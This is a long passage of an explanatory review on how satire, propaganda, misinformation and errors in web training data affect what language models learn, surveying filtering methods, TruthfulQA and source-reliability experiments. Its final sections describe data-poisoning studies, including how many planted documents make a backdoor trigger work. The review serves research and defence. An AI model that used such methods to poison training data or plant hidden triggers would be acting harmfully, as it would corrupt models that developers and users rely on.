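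The content of a comment made little difference to whether its page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and pages with test text passed 5.5% of the time. One test comment stated that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page had a quality score about 300 times the threshold for the page's topic.

These rates come from one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The 3.4% figure is too high if some websites block automated comments in ways that a stored copy doesn't reveal. The rates also don't measure whether the surviving text changes a model's answers, which Graf and colleagues examined by training small models on it.

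### Rewriting by a model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style. This is much better at removing text that doesn't read like language than at removing fluent claims. Graf and colleagues tried it on 300 pages whose comments asserted that one company or product was better than a rival. After GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, the assertion survived in 65.3% of the pages. When the inserted text was random characters, it survived in only 1.2%.

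A collection called Reddit-to-Flashcards supplies 5.9% of the tokens in the second stage of Olmo 3's training. The Allen Institute picked out forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini turn posts and their replies into multiple-choice questions. Choosing academic forums presumably keeps out many jokes, and GPT-4o-mini may have corrected or skipped some of the rest. But a sarcastic reply that gets through becomes the right answer to a quiz question, without the tone that showed it was a joke. Ettinger and colleagues report that the flashcards raised a model's MMLU score by 3 points, but they do not give an error rate for the cards.

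### How much satire the collections contain

Nobody seems to have published a count of satirical pages in an open training collection. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides the web addresses in three large collections and page statistics for every site in 96 Common Crawl releases. Anyone with a list of satirical sites could use this data to count their pages.

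The available counts cover other kinds of unreliable sources. In 2023 The Washington Post ranked the websites in C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a Google collection that Meta used for its first LLaMA model. Gizmodo reported that the Russian state outlet RT and the far-right site Breitbart were both among the top 200, even though Google had cleaned the collection.

Satirical sites must make up a very small share of training data, because there are few of them and the collections are so large. The final Dolma 3 mix has 3.15 billion web documents, so a site with 10,000 articles would account for about three in a million even if every article survived filtering. That share would hardly matter except in a data void, a topic on which little else has been written, such as how many rocks a person should eat each day.

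Joking forum replies are harder to count than articles because they appear at the same web address as sincere replies, so a list of sites can't separate the two.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for state propaganda in Common Crawl and then for traces of it in a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

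The growth is steep, but 40,000 pages is about 0.002% of a single monthly release of Common Crawl, which contains roughly 2 billion. The risk lies in data voids, and DFRLab expects it to be greater in languages with less training text.

The timing is also relevant to the dispute over whether Pravda had "groomed" chatbots. When Alyukov and colleagues questioned four chatbots in April 2025, Common Crawl had only recently begun to collect the site in large amounts, which supports their view that the propaganda in the chatbots' answers came from web searches. Models trained since then may have learned it from their training data.

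DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned the Pravda pages, so it tested Llama 3.1 405B on older propaganda. It needed a large base model with public weights, and this model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. In January 2023 RT had published an article repeating a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. When given the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The model also completed a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

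The model had clearly memorized the RT article, since nothing else could have supplied the wording. The reason is less clear. DFRLab points out that Common Crawl captured the article at least 17 times in 2023, but the first deduplication step in the Dolma 3 pipeline would reduce 17 identical captures to one, and Meta runs its own deduplication. Reposts with different surrounding text may have mattered more than repeated captures of the same page. As with the microscopy phrase, completing the passage doesn't show that the model would assert its claim when asked about Ukraine.

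Common Crawl had also collected nearly 10,000 pages from "Reliable Russian News", a propaganda site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but the model could not continue any of the articles that DFRLab tried. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing their wording, which this test can't detect. Propaganda sites belonging to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, load their articles only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl's crawler does not do this, so the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text.

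DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and removing bad material before training, because it regards retraining as the only way to fix a model afterwards. This advice is sensible for a propaganda network with known web addresses, where removal would lose little of value, but it is harder to apply to satire.

### The case for and against filtering out satire

A list of satirical websites would be the easiest filter to add, because pipelines already block spam by address and including a few hundred more addresses would take almost no extra work. *CRED-1* (2026), an open list of unreliable sites, contains 2,672 domains from two older lists, one of which has a category for satire. But a list of this kind would have missed the Reddit comment about glue, the geological company's copy of the rocks article and the hot-dog ranking on a journalist's personal site. It also works poorly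 for sites that mix true, fake and satirical news. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (2017) left out such sites because experts would have had to label each article.

A classifier could judge articles one at a time, but small classifiers tend to learn to recognize the publisher or topic instead of satire. The 2017 researchers never put the same satirical site in both the training and the test data, since otherwise a program could succeed by recognizing the site's house style. *SaRoCo* (2021), a collection of 55,608 Romanian news articles, warns that if satirists mostly mock one party, a classifier may label any article about that party's politicians as satire. Filtering training data with such a classifier would delete real political news.

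Large models understand satire much better than small ones. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked models to explain articles from The Onion and its Australian equivalent, The Betoota Advocate. Four small open models often restated the invented people and events as fact. With a plain prompt, their explanations of the Australian articles averaged between 2.0 and 2.8 out of 5, while two GPT-5.6 models scored 4.9 or more. Another model did the scoring, and the human raters who checked a sample agreed poorly with one another on explanations. The task also presupposed that each article was satire, so it did not measure how well the models spot satire among ordinary pages.

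If a large model can spot jokes and errors, a developer could copy the FineWeb-Edu method, in which a large model labels a sample and a small classifier learns from the labels. Computing time is not the obstacle. Running the educational classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, while Olmo 3's developers spent about 113,000 GPU-hours on the final extension of one post-training run.

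Satire is hard to filter out because it is rare. Suppose one page in 10,000 is satirical, and a classifier catches 95% of satirical pages but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10 million pages, it would remove 950 of the 1,000 satirical ones and 99,990 others. Less than 1% of the pages it removed would be satire.

A filter for false text would probably remove fiction and humour by mistake more often than other writing, because they also describe invented people and events as if they were real. Existing quality filters can already penalise literature unintentionally. When Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels.

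If developers filtered by claim instead of by style, they would also remove fact-checks, because an article that debunks a hoax has to repeat it. Deleting every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would remove the bad scans, but also the articles in which Retraction Watch and Snoswell and colleagues explain that no such technique exists. Any trace of the phrase left in the data would then go uncorrected.

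The strongest argument for keeping satire may be that a model never trained on it would probably be worse at recognizing a joke on a retrieved page, which is the likely failure behind the glue and rocks answers. Gupta and colleagues found some indirect support for this. All four small models identified the type of narrator more accurately in The Onion than in The Betoota Advocate. The researchers think this may be due to greater familiarity with American satire, but they note that the two publications also differ in style and subject.

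A general filter for satire doesn't seem worthwhile, and narrower changes would remove less text and do more good. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should separate readers' comments from the article, so that developers can drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also keep a satirical article but put the site's name back at the top of the text, since extraction tends to remove that cue.

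## What a model learns when its sources disagree

Filtered training data still contains contradictions, such as superstitions alongside the articles that debunk them, and real news alongside parodies. In the bridge example, the model that best fitted ten conflicting pages gave each year a probability equal to its share of the pages. Real models follow this rule fairly closely, but the form of an error, the style of the surrounding text and sometimes the text's apparent source can shift the result.

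### Frequency

How often a fact appears in the training text is a good predictor of whether a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts appeared in a model's pretraining data and compared this with the model's answers at six points during training. Across the individual languages, the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often. The correlation emerged early and strengthened as training continued.

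When two versions of a fact compete, a model can learn both. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 4 billion weights (trained them further on a small dataset) on facts with two conflicting answers. GPT-2 XL then gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and Qwen3 gave them 0.37 each. When a fact had only one answer, the models gave it a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. Across different wordings of the same question, three of the four models produced both answers more than 65% of the time.

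A model that answers a question correctly may also have learned a false answer, and may give it if the question is worded differently. Adding correct pages to the training data should make the false answer less likely but may not remove it.

### Imitative falsehoods

Frequency also explains why models repeat superstitions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the text a model trained on. GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 is not one, because the model hadn't learned to multiply. A larger model should make fewer mistakes like that, but it should also be better at reproducing what people write, including their misconceptions. Lin and colleagues therefore expected larger models to give more imitative falsehoods.

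TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov made up for his stories. This is much like taking a joke as fact, since Asimov wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. An answer such as "I have no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

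Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family scored 17% lower than a model one-sixtieth its size. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version replied only "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The mirror example suggests that small models did well partly because they said so little. This can't fully explain the result, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where no model could avoid the question. The researchers had also dropped some questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which might have left them with oddly worded ones, but GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used to choose the questions, showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so popular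 misconceptions are the most likely reason for the original result.

The trend has not continued in newer models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM on ten other tasks where larger models had done worse. Average performance fell with size at first, then rose in the largest models. In *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's creators reported that the most capable models now often score highest. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance. That model has long been superseded.

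Post-training accounts for part of this improvement, but larger base models now tend to do better too. Base models still score well below chat models that match them on general knowledge and mathematics tests. Lin and colleagues were right that imitating web text is a poor way to make a model truthful, but the problem has not kept getting worse as models grow, as they expected it would.

The newer scores call for caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by Alex Turner under the pen name TurnTrout, showed that a simple program could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was a good guess. TruthfulQA's creators replaced that version with one that has one right and one wrong option per question. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which the creators took as a sign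 that models had not been exploiting the flaw. This is weak evidence, because random guessing is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with the original five or six. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on the answers.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 base models were generally more susceptible to misleading examples placed before a question in the prompt. This result concerns how a model uses text in its prompt, so it doesn't show that larger models store more falsehoods.

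### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Suppose twenty pages give the year a bridge opened. Ten say 1931, and the other ten each contain a different misprint. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 1931 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 5%. Its most likely answer is correct, even though half the pages are wrong. If the ten wrong pages had all copied the same misprint, the model would give each of the two years a probability of 50%.

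Krestnikov tested whether models favor correct answers or only reproduce answers as often as they appear in the training data. The main experiments used small models trained from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong step-by-step solution. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

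Researchers usually compare a correct solution with one wrong solution and count how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. This method overstates the model's preference for truth. In the bridge example, the model gives 1931 ten times the probability of any particular misprint, so 1931 is more probable in every comparison, even though the model has only copied the frequencies in its training text.

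Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, about 12 on average. The correct solution's share is then

$$s=\frac{c}{c+f_1+f_2+\dots+f_n}$$

Here $c$ is the model's probability for the correct solution, and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are its probabilities for the $n$ possible wrong ones. In the bridge example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. In Krestnikov's main experiments, a model that copied frequencies would also score 50%, no matter how many forms the errors could take.

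| Weights in the model | Random errors: usual pairwise test | Random errors: correct solution's share | One false rule: correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors. That is nine points above chance, a real preference but much smaller than the 37 points the pairwise test suggests. On a separate set of problems, the share was 59.4%.

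Small models spread some of their probability over solutions that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred wrong solutions. On a related set of problems with no errors in the data, the smallest model gave the correct solution a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

When the false solutions all followed one consistent rule, every model gave the correct solution the higher probability slightly less than half the time. The share was below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

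Krestnikov also replaced the single false rule with two, picking one at random for each problem. The pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct solution's share stayed at 48%. The first version of the paper used this rise as its main evidence that models favor truth because it is easier to compress. Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument, and the revised paper treats compression only as the motivation for the experiments.

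An error may do less damage when the model can't predict it. Krestnikov compared random errors with learnable ones in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. The learnable errors followed a rule based on the last digit of a number in the problem. The correct solution's share was 55% to 57% with random errors and 43% to 45% with learnable ones. Even with learnable errors, the correct solution remained more probable than the wrong solution the rule produced. The lower share may only mean that the models had become less certain of the arithmetic.

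A model can still slightly favor the correct solution when an error is consistent. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct solution a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

Consistent errors did much more harm when they outnumbered correct solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, that rose to 90%. Comparing pairs is a fair test here because each correct solution has only one false alternative. Random errors did less harm. When they made up 80% of the solutions, the correct solution still received 36.1% of the probability. The other 64% was divided among about eight possible errors, so the correct solution could still be the most likely single answer.

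The difference also appeared in the answers the models wrote. The 86-million-weight models solved 52.8% of test problems when trained on random errors, but 35.5% when trained on a consistent false rule. This gap can arise without a preference for truth because, as with the scattered misprints, random errors split the probability among different wrong answers.

Krestnikov's data was mostly mathematics, with no jokes or hoaxes from the web. The test closest to ordinary writing used Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program consistently swapped names, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs assigned the original a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

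If the results carry over to large models and web text, most scanning errors should do little harm, because each one garbles the text differently. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is an exception, since the same wrong phrase appeared in several papers. Propaganda networks and jokes that people repost unchanged would be a greater concern, because both repeat the same claim. A satirical claim published once should matter less, because the model would also learn from every serious page on the subject.

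### The advantage of newspaper style

When two conflicting claims are equally common, writing style can determine which one a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to help create biographies of 1,000 people, all invented so that the model they tested had no earlier knowledge of them. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles. In one example, a newspaper-style biography has Olivia Hamilton born in Nanjing in 2012, while a novel-style one has her born in Paris in 1803.

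The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 7B on five biographies in each style for every person. They counted how often the model gave a higher probability to one style's facts than to the other's. A model with no preference would score 50%.

When sources disagreed, the model favored facts from newspaper-style text over facts from social media posts in 60.7% of pairs and over facts from novels in 63.9%. It favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally, at 50.3%. It favored correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5% of pairs. Krestnikov's objection to pairwise tests doesn't apply, since each fact conflicted with only one other.

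The preference for newspaper style is modest and varies by topic and model. Newspaper style beat novel style in 80.1% of pairs about birth dates but only 55.0% of pairs about employers. It beat social media style in 77.3% of pairs in Pythia-6.9B and 57.2% in a DeepSeek model. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with size. Newspaper style beat novel style by about as much when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the wording of the test sentences doesn't explain the result.

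Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their training data. Dates in newspapers usually match dates elsewhere, while dates in novels often don't. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and began each biography with "According to" and a newspaper's name.

For some people, the training data also included biographies in a neutral style that supported one newspaper group or the other. For the test people, it included only the two conflicting reports. When nine out of ten of the extra biographies supported the first group, the model tended to favor that group's claims about the test people. When the support was equal, it showed almost no preference. The same pattern appeared when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

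The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the extra biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. This is fairly strong evidence that agreement with other text can create or remove a style preference. It doesn't prove that pretraining created the original preference this way, because all the experiments used fine-tuning on invented biographies.

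News satire is written in newspaper style, so it may have the same advantage as real news. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues didn't test satire. If so, a model would be more likely to learn a false claim from The Onion than from sarcastic Reddit replies that repeated it equally often. The bixonimania preprints would have the same advantage because they resemble scientific reports.

Their explanation also suggests how a model might learn to discount satire. Claims in satirical articles rarely agree with other pages, so a model that could tell The Onion from a real newspaper might learn less from The Onion. It would need a cue such as the site's name or a recognizable style of humour, but text extraction often removes the name.

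### Learning from source labels

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model can learn that a source is reliable and then learn more from that source's later claims. Two random strings of letters represented the sources, so the model couldn't have earlier associations with them.

The researchers gave famous people made-up names. A training example might contain a string identifying the source, followed by "xyz Cleopatra", which defined "xyz" as a name for Cleopatra. Other examples were questions about xyz, such as what she did, with the answer "queen". Definitions from one source always matched the answers in the data, and those from the other never did.

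Researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on this data, then trained it on new definitions from both sources, this time without any questions. The model then answered questions about the new names better when the definition came from the reliable source. Nothing in the second round of training showed which definitions were right, so the difference must have come from the first round. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and in the Pythia family it first became noticeable in the model with 1 billion weights.

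The researchers also made the reliable source sometimes wrong and the unreliable one sometimes right. When each label was 95% predictive, the model learned false definitions from the usually reliable source better than true ones from the usually unreliable source. A model that learned this way from real text could be especially vulnerable to errors in good publications, such as the journal article that described bixonimania as real.

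The effect may be small in practice. The model still learned something from the unreliable source. In one test, it learned better from a new source than from the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. The effect also weakened as each weight update used more examples, and it effectively disappeared when each update used nearly the whole dataset. The researchers describe their datasets as toys and call for tests on the kind of data that real language models train on.

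The researchers offer a partial explanation for the effect. Each training example changes the model's weights in some direction. After the first round, the change from a reliable source's new definition was more similar to the change from the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also helped the model answer the questions. The researchers are not sure what causes this similarity.

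Labels probably work best when they come before the text they describe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no effect for several word orders that put the person's real name before the made-up name or the source. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal activity no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. This makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, since a label at the end can't affect how it processes the earlier words.

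Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare their work with an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string before useful training documents. The model then answered questions about those documents more accurately. For Allen-Zhu and Li, "useful" depended on how many documents covered a subject, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a source agreed with other data.

A developer could apply the idea by putting each page's domain name at the start of its text, so that "theonion.com" came before every Onion article. The experiments with invented newspapers and random strings make this worth trying, but they don't show how well it would work with real satirical sites. Domain names also wouldn't help with sarcastic comments, which share a domain with sincere ones.

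### Truthful and untruthful personas

Real pages don't carry reliability labels, but a model may infer something similar from their style and content. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group writers into "personas" based on shared features, such as formality and agreement on certain facts. A model could then infer from the prompt which persona is likely to continue it, and answer accordingly.

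If this account is right, a model's internal activity after it reads a question should indicate whether its answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the internal activity of Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, after it had read a question from TruthfulQA but before it answered. The classifier's score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, reached about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable.

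Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. Training on false answers instead reduced the automatic score to 10%. The training questions gave no factual information about the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general than individual corrections. Training on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness.

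The model may partly have learned a test-taking habit. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, graded by humans, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so learning to repeat misconceptions seems to have transferred better than learning to avoid them.

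Joshi and colleagues then built a small artificial setting to test where personas come from. Invented writers produced equations using symbols that each had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol might truly mean addition, but some writers used it for subtraction. In one version, some writers were usually right about every symbol and others were usually wrong. In another, each writer was right about different symbols, so no group was generally truthful.

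Small models trained on these equations were tested on writers using a symbol those writers had never used in the training data. When the data included a truthful group, the models predicted correct equations from a truthful writer and incorrect ones from an untruthful writer. Without such a group, the predictions showed no clear pattern, and the models predicted incorrect equations even from the most truthful writer. To identify a truthful writer, the models needed both correct statements and something that connected those statements to each other.

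The models also appeared to calculate both answers before choosing one. Classifiers could predict the true answer from the models' internal activity with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%, whichever kind of writer the prompt named. Their accuracy was below 50% for an unrelated calculation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may improve truthfulness by changing which answer a model picks, without teaching it a new one. If that is also true of large models, the false answer may remain in the weights after the model stops giving it.

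The persona account could explain why larger base models now do better on TruthfulQA. A small model may learn only that "seven years of bad luck" often follows a broken mirror. A larger one might also learn that people who discuss superstitions write differently from people who explain what actually happens. This is speculation, and changes in training data could also explain the improvement.

Personas offer little protection in a data void. Joshi and colleagues say their hypothesis implies that a model can't generalize to subjects on which its training data contains no truthful statements. If the only page about an invented disease says the disease is real, a model that has learned to write like a careful doctor still has no other information about it.

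### When credibility made little difference

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that removing the signs of credibility from a false document makes its claims harder to learn, as would be expected if models learn mainly from credible sources. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a large chat model, on tens of thousands of machine-written documents that presented a false claim as true.

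One experiment tested the effect of credibility by having a second model rewrite the documents containing the false claims. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. The model under study adopted the false claims about equally in all three cases.

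Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced acceptance of the false claim on some tests. The largest drop came on a test in which the model compared highly technical descriptions, so part of that drop may come from a mismatch between the training text and the test. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, and Slocum and colleagues could not tell which change caused the reduction.

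Agreement between the documents mattered much more than who had supposedly written them. In a separate experiment, the researchers started with documents that contradicted one another, mentioned the false claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent, or having them state the claim more directly, greatly increased the model's acceptance of it, while making them look more realistic had much less effect.

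These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues and of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but the experiments differ. Li and colleagues gave a model two equally common versions of each fact, so even a slight preference for one style could affect which version prevailed. Slocum and colleagues trained on thousands of documents that all supported the same false claim, though the model had already learned many facts that contradicted it. With so much repetition, an institution's name may have had little effect on what the model learned.

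The experiments also tested different kinds of credibility. Replacing a famous university with an invented one leaves a document's style almost unchanged, and Slocum and colleagues saw an effect only when they changed the language itself. The university names also had not been linked to true or false claims through the kind of training that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used. Together, the experiments suggest that a source's name matters most when a model has repeatedly seen whether that source agrees with other text, and when the competing claims are otherwise evenly matched.

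What the model had already learned mattered more. Slocum and colleagues had the original model choose between each of 24 false claims and the truth, and measured the probability it gave to the false claim. On most of their tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the model absorbed the claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

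By this measure, bixonimania, an invented eye condition, should be easier to teach a model than the advice to eat a rock every day. The model's training data probably includes many explanations of why people shouldn't swallow stones, but no statement that bixonimania doesn't exist.

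## How much false text it takes, and what later training leaves of it

Slocum and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of documents for each false claim, whereas most jokes appear on the web once or a few times. Other researchers have varied the amount of false text to see how little is enough. Their answers range from 250 documents to about 10,000, partly because they planted different things and partly because they measured the amount differently. Some counted documents, some measured the false text as a share of all the training text, and one team measured it as a share of the text about the same facts.

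### From one document to ten thousand

In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the model typically began to treat a false claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims took more documents. For plausible claims, repeating a much smaller set of documents many times worked about as well. For one very implausible claim, the model's score on open-ended questions about the claim fell from 80% to 50% when it was trained on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones.

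*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) provides the closest evidence on the effect of a single stray page. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on documents about 40 false facts. The model's "belief rate" was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Some of that 8% may be facts the model would have got wrong anyway. One page among the trillions of tokens in pretraining should also have less effect, because the model read these documents after its main training and in a much smaller dataset.

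The size of the effect also depends on how researchers test for it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful ones. At a dose of 1,000 (presumably documents), the models chose the false answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time. In a game where the same fact should have guided their choice of card, the false choice became only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common. Training on truthful text afterwards restored the direct answers but not the decisions based on them. Testing with direct questions can therefore overstate both how much a planted claim influences a model and how fully later training corrects it.

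### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment on how much false text it takes to affect a model. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government website, describes the experiment as a simulated data-poisoning attack. Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful text where developers will use it for training.

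Alber and colleagues started from The Pile, a public collection of training text, and picked 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, they had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered collections made more false statements about the targeted topics and produced more harmful text about other medical subjects.

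The researchers then tested a smaller share of false text. In their main result, which Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost five dollars to generate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, says the 4.8% refers to answers to adversarial prompts, so it doesn't show how often ordinary patients would see a false answer. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this share, but gives no rate for an unaltered model.

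The dose was larger, relative to other text on the same topic, than the figure of 0.001% suggests. The 60 topics together appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, an average of 0.075% per topic. If vaccines were a typical topic, the false articles would have made up roughly 1% of the text that mentioned them. Most text that mentions vaccines doesn't address any particular false claim, so the false articles would have made up an even larger share of the text on that claim.

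Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the damage. A benchmark that covers all of medicine can easily miss a small change in answers about vaccines, though NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, calls the result unexpected.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that an attacker needs more false articles when a model is trained on more text. A large experiment published later in 2025 found that this assumption is wrong for one kind of attack.

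### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden response that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already planted one in models with 604 million to 7 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They tested four shares of poisoned text, from 0.0001% to 0.1% of the training text. The backdoor clearly worked at 0.001% and above, even after post-training. But they used the same amount of training text for every model, so they couldn't tell whether the effect depended on the share of poisoned text or the total amount of it.

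Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens.

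They measured success by perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 200 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger phrase meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

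Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text, because packing many poisoned examples into one update made each example less effective.

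The researchers trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. No model learned a false claim, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 joke articles could make any model believe a joke. Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it directly in a base model, and that it is unclear whether more complex behaviors follow the same pattern.

There is also a reason to expect false claims to behave differently. Suppose $k$ pages support a false answer and $m$ equally influential pages give the true one. As in the bridge example, the model that best fits this text gives the false answer the probability

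$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so $m$ is close to zero and the fraction stays close to 1 however much clean text the developer adds. When a false claim is about a familiar subject, though, the training text also includes true pages on that subject. With 250 false pages and 250 true ones, the fraction is 50%. If the developer collects ten times as much text and finds 2,500 true pages but no more false ones, the fraction falls to 9%. The number of false pages needed to keep it at 50% grows with the collection.

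A data void is more like the trigger phrase. If nobody has written seriously about an invented disease, extra training text adds no competing pages, and a fixed number of false pages might be enough for a model of any size. Souly and colleagues didn't test this. The number could be well above 250, since a model has to learn particular details to describe a disease but can produce gibberish with any random tokens.

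### False claims in later updates

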